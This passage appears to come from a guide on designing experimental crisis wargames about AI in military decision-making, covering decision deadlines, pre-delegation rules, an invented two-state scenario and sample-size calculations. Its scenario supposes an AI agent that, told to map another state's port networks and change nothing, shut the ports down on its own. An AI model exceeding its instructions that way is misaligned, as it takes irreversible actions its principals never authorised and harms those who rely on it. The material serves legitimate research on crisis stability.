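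In a two-sided game, State B's players face the harder decision. At noon their contractor reports that its agent closed the ports. If they confess, they accept responsibility for the outage on State B's behalf but deny that anyone intended it, and they can't be sure that State A will believe the denial. If they stay silent, State A's estimate remains at 61 per cent, though State B's players don't know it is that high.

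## Building short decision times into the scenario

State A's cabinet had nine hours to decide about the ports, and the clue that might have changed its decision came three hours after the deadline. A missile warning may leave only minutes. The designer has to decide why time is short before setting a clock, because a measure that helps with one cause can be useless against another.

### Why leaders run out of time

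Some deadlines are physical, meaning that an option disappears at a certain moment whatever anyone believes. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the United States would have less than 15 minutes of warning before a North Korean launch, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Earlier detection or faster orders would help in meeting such a deadline.

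The fear that a rival will act first also creates a deadline, but nobody can look up how long it is. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argued in 2020 that the side whose forces observe, decide and act faster will have an overwhelming advantage in future wars. Leaders who believe this will want to hurry even when the other side is doing nothing. A convincing telephone call could give them hours more to decide, while faster weapons might only make them more afraid.

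Too much information uses up the time leaders have to decide. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in a 2025 US Air Force trial, two commercial systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour. That is about 300 per problem, so a commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for each problem. The systems also ranked their solutions, so the commander could read only the first few, but then the ranking would largely determine the choice. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) describes this effect, in which commanders keep their formal authority while algorithms increasingly determine which information they see and which courses of action look feasible in the time they have.

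If a machine already has permission to act, people may have no time to decide. Missile interceptors and programs that counter cyberattacks can react before anyone has read the warning. People made the decision when they switched the system to automatic, perhaps weeks earlier, and ten extra minutes in the crisis would not let them reconsider it.

Players will describe all four problems as "not enough time". The note-taker should ask which one they mean.

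### Forty minutes

In the running example, whose states and figures are invented, it is 20:30 on the day of the port outage. Satellite images show crews uncovering the eight launchers in State B's forest, and State A's experts estimate that the missiles could be ready to fire at 21:10. If State A wants to destroy the launchers first, the order has to reach its own forces within those 40 minutes. Combining the data takes 6 minutes, convening the leaders 8 and passing the order 5. The rest is for deliberation:

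40 − 6 − 8 − 5 = 21 minutes

AI software that combines the data in 1 minute raises State A's decision time to 26 minutes. But State B has also bought software, and its missiles can now be ready in 25 minutes instead of 40. This leaves State A's leaders 25 − 1 − 8 − 5 = 11 minutes to decide.

| Minutes left for deliberation in State A | State B needs 40 minutes | State B needs 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
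| State A combines its data in 6 minutes | 21 | 6 |
| State A combines its data in 1 minute | 26 | 11 |

State A gains five minutes from its software in either column, so it has good reason to buy it. State B's faster forces take fifteen minutes away from State A. If State B faces the same figures, it will make the same choice, and both governments will go from 21 minutes to 11, even though each chose sensibly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would not arise if faster forces shortened the window by only three minutes, because both sides would then end up with 23 minutes, two more than at the start.

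The two governments also can't easily show each other how they will use the time they save. State A may want five more minutes of discussion, but State B has to plan for the possibility that State A will strike five minutes sooner.

Faster software can shorten the decision only so much, because convening the leaders and passing the order still take 13 minutes. In June 2026 the US Air Force and Space Force tested AI tools for battle management, the work of directing forces during a fight. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that air battle managers are expected to prepare information about space and cyber operations but have no authority to carry out those operations, so they have to wait for someone else's approval however fast they finish.

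The minutes saved also depend on the software working. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, points out that each layer between the sensors and a human decision-maker speeds up a missile warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. If State B's hackers disable State A's software, State A is back to 6 minutes (the top right cell of the table).

How much the lost minutes matter depends on what the leaders could have learnt in them. Suppose they can send a reconnaissance aircraft that reports after 15 minutes, is as accurate as the satellite system and errs independently of it. In the crisis version of the earlier calculation, one alert raises the probability of strike preparations to 84 per cent. If the aircraft then finds nothing, the probability falls to 21 per cent, far below the 60 per cent threshold for a strike under the waiting rule. Leaders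 with 21 minutes would have this report before deciding, but leaders with 11 would not. Extending the time from 21 minutes to 26 may change nothing, because the aircraft would have reported in time anyway.

### Fast plans and slow decisions

Saving five minutes is modest by the standard of recent trials. The US Air Force runs a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, in August 2025, machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. But fast recommendations were not always valid, and the U.S. Department of War mentions a case in which adjusting one algorithm would have raised the valid share from 70 per cent to more than 90.

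DASH 3 followed in Las Vegas that September, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports for the Air Force that software produced plans in under one minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans and 48 per cent of the people's to be viable and tactically valid. This compares the best of several tools with people's typical performance.

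The comparison also put the human planners at a disadvantage in other ways, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, spacecraft and electronic signals. They had received a package of about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand and often forgot the details. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet in that package so that its software could use it. Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. DASH 3 therefore makes the drop from 6 minutes to 1 in the running example plausible for one task, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a government would decide.

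AI might even slow governments' decisions. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, attended by experts on technology and the region. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences, the experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind it. They needed to understand why it recommended an action and wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room.

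AI also gave policymakers more to check. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Policymakers would have to find out whether it was real while the public demanded a tougher response, and proof that it was fake might come too late to calm the public.

In the 40-minute example, a few minutes of questioning can use up the time the software saves. If State A's leaders spend seven of their 26 minutes asking how the software reached its conclusion, they have 19 left, two fewer than they would have had without the software. The questioning may still be worth the time. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an assistant could challenge the group's assumptions and point out alternatives it had missed, although a slower government could also lose the initiative.

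Under severe time pressure, the same group might stop asking questions. One of the experts compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the pressure to go along with the AI to grow when time is short, which would make automation bias worse. Much depends on how well the leaders know the system. The Carnegie experts were considering an imaginary assistant for the first time, and a cabinet that had used one for a year would probably have fewer questions. The workshop did not time decisions, so the idea that AI could slow them is a well-argued possibility, which a game could test by timing its players.

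### RAND's thinking machines

RAND's 2020 game was set in a future where everyone had AI and autonomous systems. China dominated East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

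The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move. China had a central AI decision-support system called Laoshi (Chinese for "teacher"). The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because China had done so little to modernise its carriers. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, but China only watched. China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on instructions from its AI. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

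China turned to submarine warfare, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalls. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

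RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves, as the foundation retells them, fit other explanations at least as well. The Americans did not understand the one-ship blockade, which would have been just as puzzling if a slow machine had chosen it. China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed targets carried little risk. The first killing came from the side that had mostly left decisions to people. RAND also blames the difference between machine decisions and human understanding, so its finding about speed needs a test in which only the speed changes.

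The cause is even harder to find because the two sides differed in more than one way. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and sent machines into the field, while China mostly let machines decide but had people in the field because its forces were less modern.

| | Mostly machines in the field | Mostly people in the field |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | Japan and the United States | No side in the game |
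| Machines decide | No side in the game | China |

RAND judged that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and that China's combination of machine decisions and crewed forces has the opposite effect. But no side in the game combined human decisions with crewed forces, or machine decisions with uncrewed ones, so the game cannot show whether the machine decisions or the exposed crews mattered more. The more cautious arrangement also had a drawback, since Japan and the United States mostly reacted while China determined when to escalate. RAND calls the report exploratory, and other players might have produced a different war or none.

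RAND's result is compatible with Carnegie's. Carnegie's imaginary assistant could only advise, so its advice had no effect until people trusted it. In RAND's game, a machine's instruction sent a destroyer to sea. A scenario should therefore state whether each machine advises or acts. Otherwise, one group of players may treat the AI as a slow adviser while another treats it as a system that can act quickly, and the organisers won't be able to compare their results.

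### Running the clock

A game has two clocks, scenario time in the invented world and room time on the players' watches. They can run at the same speed for the 40-minute crisis, but the port outage lasts all day, so the organisers have to compress it. If an hour of scenario time passes in ten minutes of room time, reading a report for three minutes uses up 18 minutes of scenario time. The players will seem overwhelmed, but only because the organisers compressed the time. It is better to jump between decisions and run the two clocks at the same speed while players deliberate. In the fast version, the organisers also don't need to act out the 14 minutes it takes to convene the leaders, combine the data and pass the order. They can start the players at 20:39 and tell them that the order must go out by 20:50.

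A countdown on the wall makes the deadline seem more certain than it is. The 40 minutes are an estimate, and a real intelligence chief might say "between half an hour and an hour". The crews may also have no orders to fire, in which case nothing happens at 21:10. The designer can instead show an ordinary clock and give the estimate, with its uncertainty, in the briefing. The designer can then see which players ask how anyone knows. A countdown makes more sense when a real system would display one, such as for an incoming missile that radar is already tracking.

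Players should know beforehand what happens if they decide nothing, because real leaders would know their own procedures. In the simplest version, State A loses the chance to strike the launchers and the game continues. The umpire would record "no strike" whether the group chose to wait or was still arguing at the deadline, so the players should note which it was. In another version, when time runs out, authority passes to a duty general, who may order an attack that no minister voted for.

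Getting information should also take game time. If answers are instant, even the most distracted staff can check everything. In the running example, a call to the radio analyst could take three minutes, a look at the original image four and the reconnaissance flight 15. The most hurried players, who have 11 minutes, cannot wait for the flight, but they have time for both the call and the image and so can still find the field kitchens that reveal the false alarm.

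Organisers should let players keep talking while the aircraft is on its way. Pausing the discussion for 15 minutes to represent the flight takes time away from the leaders for work that the pilot does. Long pauses also teach players to stop asking questions. If hurried leaders then ask few questions during the game, this is partly a result of the pauses.

Designers can also confuse a shortage of time with a shortage of attention. The DASH event that the Air Force reported in September 2026 collected data on workload (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Designers of a crisis game can do this with little effort by asking players after each move how much of the material they read. If players finished early but had read only a third of it, a longer deadline might not have helped.

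### Rules written before the crisis

Pre-delegation means authorising subordinates or machines in advance to act without a further order. Players in a game can both grant this authority and see it used. During a calm period in the scenario, they write a few rules, each with a condition, an action, a person who may cancel it and an expiry date. The organisers read each rule back to check that they have understood it. When the crisis comes, the umpire carries out the rules exactly as written while the players watch.

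Suppose State A's players write this rule:

> If the warning system reports strike preparations from two sources, and the leaders cannot meet within five minutes, the bombers take off.

The rule's two conditions offer less protection than they seem to. The first is met because the earlier alert had two sources, though one was an image and the other was an analyst who had already seen the image's label. The second is always met because convening the leaders takes eight minutes. The bombers take off because of one mislabelled convoy, and State B's satellites detect them in the air. The umpire must apply the rule to what the screen shows, since neither a machine nor a duty officer would have access to the ground truth.

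Afterwards, the organisers ask each player privately whether they would have given the order that the advance rule produced. Other groups can face the same crisis without any rules and decide on the spot. A large difference between the rule's orders and these groups' decisions would show that people approve actions in advance that they would not choose at the time. The organisers should also ask players for their reasons, because ministers who expect to panic may trust a rule they set earlier more than their judgement during the crisis.

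The right to cancel needs the same scrutiny. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation distinguishes systems with a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision, from those with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. If State A's rule allows two minutes to cancel, the human on the loop is a duty officer, because the cabinet can't meet in that time. The players should name that officer and decide whether he or she may overrule them.

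Pre-delegation can also give leaders more time. Suppose the players allow the duty officer to send the reconnaissance aircraft without asking. In the fast version, it leaves at 20:31 and reports at 20:46, four minutes before the leaders must decide. Without pre-delegation, they would have had no report. State B might misread the flight, but that is a smaller risk than putting bombers in the air. A designer who lets players pre-delegate only decisions about weapons will miss this use.

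The organisers also have to decide whether State B learns of the rules, because a secret rule cannot deter anyone. In RAND's game, players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, though the fully autonomous missile defences at the Senkakus got no reaction. The Carnegie experts considered a version in which China had taken people out of the decision and made this known to show its commitment. They found China's intentions very hard to interpret, because they could no longer tell whether a person or an AI had chosen a move. In a two-sided game, the organisers can announce the rules to State B's players and see whether they believe the announcement.

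### Haste of the organisers' own making

A game with an 11-minute clock may well find that leaders act hastily, but the organisers may have created that haste by choosing the clock. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH work, told Breaking Defense that the operators in DASH 3 had to be under stress and had one hour for problems outside their normal training. That is a reasonable way to imitate combat, but it means the 48 per cent comes from people whom the organisers had deliberately hurried. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley reports how the same people did with more time.

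Psychologists have long linked time pressure to worse decisions. Organisers can measure this effect in a particular crisis game by adding an untimed control group. These players receive the same briefing and still know that State B's missiles could be ready at 20:55, but the organisers stop scenario time while the players talk. League and Dawson criticise analytic games for running too few control baselines, and this game needs one because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

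Untimed players must not receive extra evidence, or the comparison will mix two effects. A further group can receive it, as in this invented result:

| Time in the room | Report from the reconnaissance aircraft | Groups that strike |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | No | 60% |
| Unlimited | No | 45% |
| Unlimited | Yes: it found no preparations | 15% |

Haste accounts for 15 percentage points and the missing report for 30. If the organisers compared only the first and last rows, they would blame haste for all 45. The two problems also have different remedies, since training might help leaders who decide badly in a hurry, while leaders who lack a report need an aircraft that leaves sooner. If 60 per cent had struck in both groups without the report, the clock would have made no measurable difference, and the organisers should look for the cause in the briefing.

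By the same formula as for the confidence score, such a test needs about 173 groups in each condition to tell 60 per cent from 45. Designers of a smaller game can still record how long the untimed groups talk before they decide. If most finish within nine minutes, the 11-minute limit did not shorten the timed groups' discussions, and any difference in their choices probably comes from feeling rushed. If the untimed groups need half an hour, the limit cut off almost two-thirds of the discussion. The notes will show what the untimed groups talked about after minute 11 and whether it changed anyone's mind.

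## One complete scenario, from hidden facts to measured results

This scenario combines the launchers in the forest, the port outage and the 40-minute warning into one game of three moves that lasts about two hours. The game is 1.5-sided, with people playing State A's cabinet. As before, both states and all figures about them are invented.

### The organisers' page

Before they write any injects, the organisers put the ground truth on one page:

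State B's leaders fear an attack, so at 04:10 on day 1 they send eight missile launchers from Base 3 into a forest to protect them. The crews have no orders to fire. On day 3 an AI agent shuts down State A's six largest ports. A security contractor in State B had told it to map the ports' networks and change nothing. Nobody ordered the shutdown, and State B's government doesn't learn the cause until the next morning. At 20:30 on day 3 the launcher crews take down their camouflage nets because State A's surveillance aircraft have found them, and at 21:30 they drive to a new hiding place. State A's warning system classifies the outage as an attack by State B, and the outage and the launchers together as preparation for a missile strike. If State A attacks the launchers, State B will fire the missiles that survive.

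These facts stay the same whatever the players believe. *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with Epistemic Wargaming* (Canyon, 2026) forbids umpires from producing an outcome that makes a team's false belief true. Even if a team is convinced that State B will fire at 21:10, nothing happens at that time.

### Three moves and a script

Move 1 begins with the alert at 04:22 on day 1. Move 2 covers the port outage on day 3, and the cabinet has until 18:00 to advise on retaliation. Move 3 starts at 20:44 that evening, when the ministers have gathered and State A's experts believe the missiles could soon be ready to fire.

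| Scenario time | What players see | What is true | What they can check | When the truth could emerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 04:22 | "Strike preparations at Base 3. Two sources." | The launchers are going into hiding | The image, which shows field kitchens; the radio analyst, who had seen the image | After four minutes, if they ask for the image |
| Day 3, 09:00 | Cranes, gates and customs computers stop at six ports | An AI agent exceeded its instructions | Whether smaller ports still work (they do) | Nine days later, when investigators would normally find the contractor |
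| Day 3, 10:00 | State B's defence minister threatened shipping last night | He knew nothing about the outage | His record: such threats on three days in ten | At once, if they ask |
| Day 3, 15:00 | Investigators find traces of an AI agent | The agent never tidied up after itself | Who else uses such agents | Nine days later |
| Day 3, 16:00 | The investigators report on who ran the agent | The contractor ran it, and nobody ordered the outage | The investigators' evidence | Immediately in half the games |
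| Day 3, 20:44 | "Strike preparations. Launchers uncovered. Port attack assessed as first phase." | The crews are about to move the launchers | A new image, which shows the kitchens packed on lorries; a call to State B | 21:30, when the launchers drive away |

Players receive only the second column, plus answers to whatever they ask. The organisers also need a running sheet. The *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form*, published by the state of Massachusetts for emergency exercises, has spaces for who delivers each inject, by what channel and to whom, the action the organisers expect, and the expected and actual times. Recording both times is useful in move 3, because an alert delivered two minutes late shortens an 11-minute discussion by almost a fifth.

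The organisers leave the earlier clue about State B's grain terminals out of this game and keep it for the debrief, because it arrived at 21:00. Some teams must decide by 20:55, so only the teams that have until 21:05 would see it in time.

The script also fixes what State A's president does between moves. Whatever the cabinet recommends in move 1, the president sends more surveillance aircraft and leaves the bombers on the ground. After move 2 the president postpones any action against State B's ports until the morning. Every team therefore enters move 3 in the same situation.

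*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that works this way. Its players, 214 national security experts in 48 teams, advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended whether warships should use a new AI-enabled defence system. In the second, the president had switched it on regardless of their advice, and it had killed members of China's maritime militia. The Hoover Institution's International Crisis Wargame also uses two scenarios that build on each other but don't depend on the players' choices.

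Players may lose interest if their choices change nothing. *Wargames as Data* (2023) makes this criticism of the International Crisis Wargame, whose one-sided play mutes the consequences of players' actions. Canyon would also object, because in his games consequences accumulate from round to round and narrow the later options, and the organisers may not reset the world. His method is meant to show how a group drifts into trouble over weeks or months, whereas an experiment has to bring dozens of teams to the same last decision. The script can raise the stakes without changing the facts by having the president tell the cabinet before move 3, "Tonight I will sign whatever you send me."

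### Roles and options

Five players form the cabinet. The national security adviser chairs the meeting and records its recommendation. The defence minister knows the forces, the intelligence chief reads the warning screen and orders checks, the foreign minister can telephone State B, and the transport minister receives the investigators' reports. If only four people come, the chair can double as transport minister. All players get the same briefing, because if one held a secret, the result would depend on whether that player shared it.

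In each move the team chooses one option:

| Severity | Option |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pull back: end the surveillance flights near the launchers |
| 2 | Wait, with no change to State A's forces |
| 3 | Protect: move leaders into shelters and disconnect the undamaged ports |
| 4 | Send the bombers into the air |
| 5 | Attack State B's computers, for example to shut down its ports |
| 6 | Strike the launchers |

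In move 3 the team can combine any of these with requests for information. The radio analyst takes three minutes and the image four, as before, and a call to State B takes five. Ministers can make these requests at the same time while the others keep talking, so even a team with 11 minutes can have every answer within five. The officer who answers in State B always reads the same sentence: "Our forces are moving for their own safety." An honest government and a lying one would both say this, so the call is weaker evidence than the image.

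The team can also send the reconnaissance aircraft as an independent check. The flight here takes 25 minutes instead of the earlier 15, so the report comes too late for every team. With a 15-minute flight, the slower teams would have more evidence as well as more time. A team that wants the report has to decide to wait for it and accept that the missiles may be ready by then.

Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no choice was best, including doing nothing. This is hard because an author who knows that the alarm is false will tend to make striking look foolish. In the scenario here, a team that wants to strike can cite the 84 per cent probability of strike preparations, which is well above the threshold in the waiting rule. A team that wants to wait can answer that the system's false-alarm rate comes from peacetime tests. It can also note from the briefing that State B prepared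 strikes in two earlier crises and called one of them off. At that rate, the probability of an attack is only 42 per cent, and the same rule favours waiting.

The president's instructions must let players make either argument. Lamparth and colleagues gave their players three ranked priorities, with the lives of American service members first and avoiding escalation last. In this scenario, the president asks the cabinet to protect the country and avoid a war, without saying which matters more. The players write down their own ranking at the end.

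### Eight versions of the same evening

To turn the game into an experiment, the organisers vary three factors, each with two levels, and keep everything else the same.

| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Strike preparations: 84%" | "Strike preparations" |
| Attribution of the outage | Investigators show that a contractor's agent acted without an order | Investigators can't say who ran the agent |
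| Time to decide in move 3 | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |

The organisers randomly assign teams to the eight versions. They should take care that each difference between versions changes only what its name describes.

The score appears on the screens in moves 1 and 3 and stays at 84 per cent, because players would otherwise react to a rise as well as to the number. The organisers' notes define it as the probability of strike preparations after one alert in a crisis, assuming the false-alarm rate measured in peacetime. If a team without the score asks how sure the system is, the answer is "The system gives no figure."

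In the version with clear attribution, State A's investigators find the agent's records in a data centre in a neutral country. The records don't come from State B because its helpfulness might have reassured the players regardless of what the records showed. Suppose investigators would find such records in 60 per cent of cases if the agent had acted alone, but in only 1 per cent if State B had ordered the outage or criminals had caused it. The probability that State B ordered the outage then falls from the earlier 61 per cent to 3 per cent. No real investigation is likely to finish in seven hours, but the experiment has to compare clear attribution with uncertain attribution.

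The warning system never receives the investigators' findings. At 20:44 it still describes the outage as the first phase of an attack, so teams with clear attribution know that half of its reasoning is wrong. If they recommend milder options than the other teams, that may be sound judgment, because they have one less reason to suspect State B. If their recommendations are no milder, automation bias is one possible explanation.

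To shorten the discussion, the organisers change one line of the briefing. State A's experts estimate that the missiles could be ready at 21:10 in one version and at 21:00 in the other. The steps other than deliberation take 19 minutes in both. In the earlier calculation, the 11 minutes came from faster software on both sides, but using faster software here would also change what half the teams are told about AI.

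The main comparison uses move 3 because only that move includes all three factors. The choice in move 1 can reflect the score, and the choice in move 2 can reflect both the score and the attribution, but nobody should learn about the evening's deadline until move 3.

Dozens of teams can't all play on one day, so word may spread that the alarm is false. The organisers can run a few extra games, outside the experiment, in which State B really is preparing to strike. Players who have heard a rumour then can't rely on it.

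### What to record

| Measure | How the organisers record it |
|---|---|
| Severity | The number of the chosen option, from 1 to 6 |
| Time used | Minutes from the alert to the written recommendation |
| Checks requested | Which of the image, the analyst and the aircraft the team asked for, and when |
| Contact attempted | Whether the team called State B, and when |
| Estimate of attack | Each player's private estimate of the probability that State B will attack within 24 hours, before and after the alert |

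The order of the six options is a judgement. Lamparth and colleagues scored their teams by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, and they call their classification subjective. In their second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, while gathering foreign intelligence counted as aggressive. That did little harm when they compared people with language models on the same scale. In this game, it would make a team that asks for a second look at the forest seem more warlike, so checks and calls have their own rows. The organisers can also ask ten people outside the project to rank the options. If they disagree about whether a cyberattack is worse than bombers in the air, the two options should get the same score.

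Time used also needs caution: it can be compared between teams with and without the score, but a difference between the two deadlines would mostly reflect the deadlines themselves, because teams with 11 minutes can't talk for 15.

The teams' private estimates of how likely an attack is help to explain their choices. Suppose the hurried teams choose more severe options than the slower teams. If they also think an attack is more likely, time pressure has changed what they believe. If their estimates match those of the slower teams, time pressure has made them more willing to act on the same belief, which means a lower threshold in the waiting rule.

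Five measures and three factors give 15 comparisons. Even if no factor has any effect, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5 per cent level, assuming the comparisons are independent. According to a commentary in Lawfare, sponsors can, at worst, influence games towards results that justify a programme, and having 15 results to choose from makes this easier. The organisers should therefore record one main measure, severity in move 3, before the first game.

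### How many teams

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the organisers want to be able to detect. Write d for the difference between two average severities, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely teams differ within one version. If the standard deviation is 1.5 steps on the scale, d = 0.8 means a difference of 1.2 steps, such as an average of 4.2 instead of 3.0. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two averages:

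n per level = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect d | Teams per level | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |

The total number of teams is twice the number per level, even though the game has eight versions, because every team counts in all three comparisons. To find the effect of the score, the organisers compare all teams that saw it with all that did not, and both groups contain the same mix of attributions and deadlines. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) explains that in medical trials, too, the number per level is multiplied by the number of levels, not by the number of groups.

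Fifty teams can't be divided evenly among eight versions, but 56 can, with seven teams in each version and 28 at each level. A weight-loss trial with the same structure, *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, went from 172 participants to 176 for this reason. Equal groups keep the estimates of the different effects uncorrelated. The extra teams also make up for a small error in the formula, since an exact calculation gives 26 teams per level. If one team in ten is likely to drop out, the organisers should invite 64.

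An effect of 0.8 is large. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter, and report that comparisons of two active teaching methods often find effects of only 0.1 to 0.3. If the confidence score has an effect of 0.3, the game needs about 350 teams to detect it. A game with 56 teams will probably miss an effect of that size, so a null result would not show that the score is harmless. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant effect of the AI system's stated accuracy or the crew's training, but with 48 teams, or about 24 per level, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 or larger.

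### When two stresses combine

The most interesting possibility is that a short deadline does more harm when nobody knows who closed the ports. Statisticians call this an interaction. In an invented result, average severity might look like this:

| Attribution | 21 minutes | 11 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Uncertain | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The interaction is the difference between the deadline's effects in the two rows, 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 steps, or 0.8 standard deviations. The deadline's average effect is 1.0 step, which describes neither row well.

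Detecting this interaction takes about four times as many teams as detecting an ordinary effect of the same size. With N teams and a standard deviation of σ, an ordinary effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 teams each, so its variance is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N. The interaction combines four averages of N/4 teams each. Each average has a variance of 4σ²/N, so the interaction's variance is 16σ²/N. To offset this increase, the organisers need about 200 teams, or 1,000 players. For comparison, the Hoover Institution's series, which began in 2018, has reportedly had over 600 players. Removing the confidence score from the experiment wouldn't reduce the number of teams needed, because the calculation for the other two factors stays the same.

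With the original 56 teams, the organisers could expect to detect an interaction only if it were at least about twice as large as the smallest main effect they can detect. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* gives the same ratio for medicine. The Spark trial was designed to detect main effects and interactions of equal size with one sample, which is consistent with this ratio if an interaction is defined as half the difference of differences, a common convention in such designs. An interaction of 0.8 then corresponds to a difference of differences of 1.6.

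Kahan and colleagues conclude that one trial generally can't serve both purposes well. This is a problem for this game because its stresses may well interact. With 56 teams, it is best to test the three ordinary effects and report each interaction as an estimate with its margin of error. A large interaction would justify a second experiment.

### Teams count, players don't

The formula should use the number of teams, 56, rather than the number of players, 280, because the organisers assign whole teams of five to versions and each team makes one recommendation. According to Naqvi and colleagues, the unit of analysis has to match the unit that the organisers assigned at random. If the formula used players, one defence minister who persuaded a team to be cautious would be counted as five cautious people.

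The private estimates do come from individuals, but players who have just argued around one table will tend to agree. Statisticians express this as an intracluster correlation, which is 0 if teammates resemble each other no more than strangers do and 1 if they all give the same answer. The number of players has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (players per team − 1) × intracluster correlation

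With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for teams of five is 3, and 280 players provide about as much information as 93 independent people. Adding new teams would provide much more information than adding players to existing teams, since doubling every team to ten players would raise that figure only to 102.

Facilitators can create the same problem. If one facilitator runs all the 11-minute games, the effects of that person's manner can't be separated from those of the time limit, so each facilitator should run a mix of versions.

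Organisers who can find only eight teams would learn more by varying a single factor, with four teams at each level, than by putting one team in each version. According to an article in War on the Rocks about experimental games on drones, so few games rule out statistical analysis, but comparing them still reveals trends in how players behave.

### The pilot

Before the experiment, three or four teams should play trial games that don't count toward the results. At least one team should play the hardest version, with uncertain attribution and an 11-minute limit. If its players are still reading the screen when time runs out, the game is measuring reading speed.

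According to the lecture slides *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a game was probably not challenging enough if every team reaches the same conclusion. If all the pilot teams wait, the organisers could remove the sentence about the strike that State B called off. If all of them strike, the experts' estimate of when the missiles will be ready may sound too certain. The slides also recommend one or two dilemmas per game, and this game already has two, the ports and the launchers.

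A pilot can give a first idea of how much teams vary, though a common rule of thumb is to use 12 teams per group even for that. Organisers should not use the pilot to estimate the effect size, d. Three teams may differ by two steps through luck alone, and because the required number of teams falls with the square of d, organisers who rely on that difference will recruit far too few. They should also leave the pilot teams out of the results once they have changed the script.

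### Questions for the debrief

Players answer the debrief questions alone and in writing before the organisers reveal the ground truth, because afterwards many will remember having doubted the alarm all along, whether or not they did.

| Question | Answer that suggests a flaw | Answer that suggests a finding |
|---|---|---|
| What did the 84 per cent mean? | "I never saw a number" | "The chance that they attack" |
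| Why didn't you ask for the image? | "I didn't know we could" | "There were already two sources" |
| Why didn't you call State B? | "I assumed the organisers had no answer ready" | "They would have lied" |
| Who closed the ports? | "An AI, because the game is about AI" | "State B, because of the minister's threat" |
| What would have changed your recommendation? | "A president who listened to us" | "A report from a second sensor" |

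An answer suggests a flaw in the game if it depends on the room, the rules or the organisers, and a finding if the same reason could arise in a real cabinet. Confusion can therefore be a finding. A player who takes 84 per cent for the probability of an attack has misread the screen, but a real minister could make the same mistake. An answer such as "Nobody would strike eight launchers when State B has others" is harder to classify, because it may be a complaint about the scenario or a sound reason for restraint. Two people who don't know which version a team played should sort the answers independently and then compare their results.

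The organisers also need to know whether the flaws were concentrated in certain versions. If a few players in every version didn't realise they could request the image, the results are noisier but the comparison is still fair. If this happened mostly in the 11-minute games, perhaps because nobody had time to read the instructions, part of the apparent effect of time pressure comes from the instructions. Dropping those teams would leave only the fastest readers among the 11-minute teams. It is better to explain aloud at the start what players can request, and run all eight versions again with new players.

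## What games with human players have found

Researchers have published at least three experiments that randomly assigned human players to versions of the same crisis that differed in one or more facts about technology. The smallest had 29 players and the largest had 580. All three used fixed stories and menus of options, like the scenario with the launchers and the ports, so the researchers could count and compare the players' choices.

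### A rival with unknown AI

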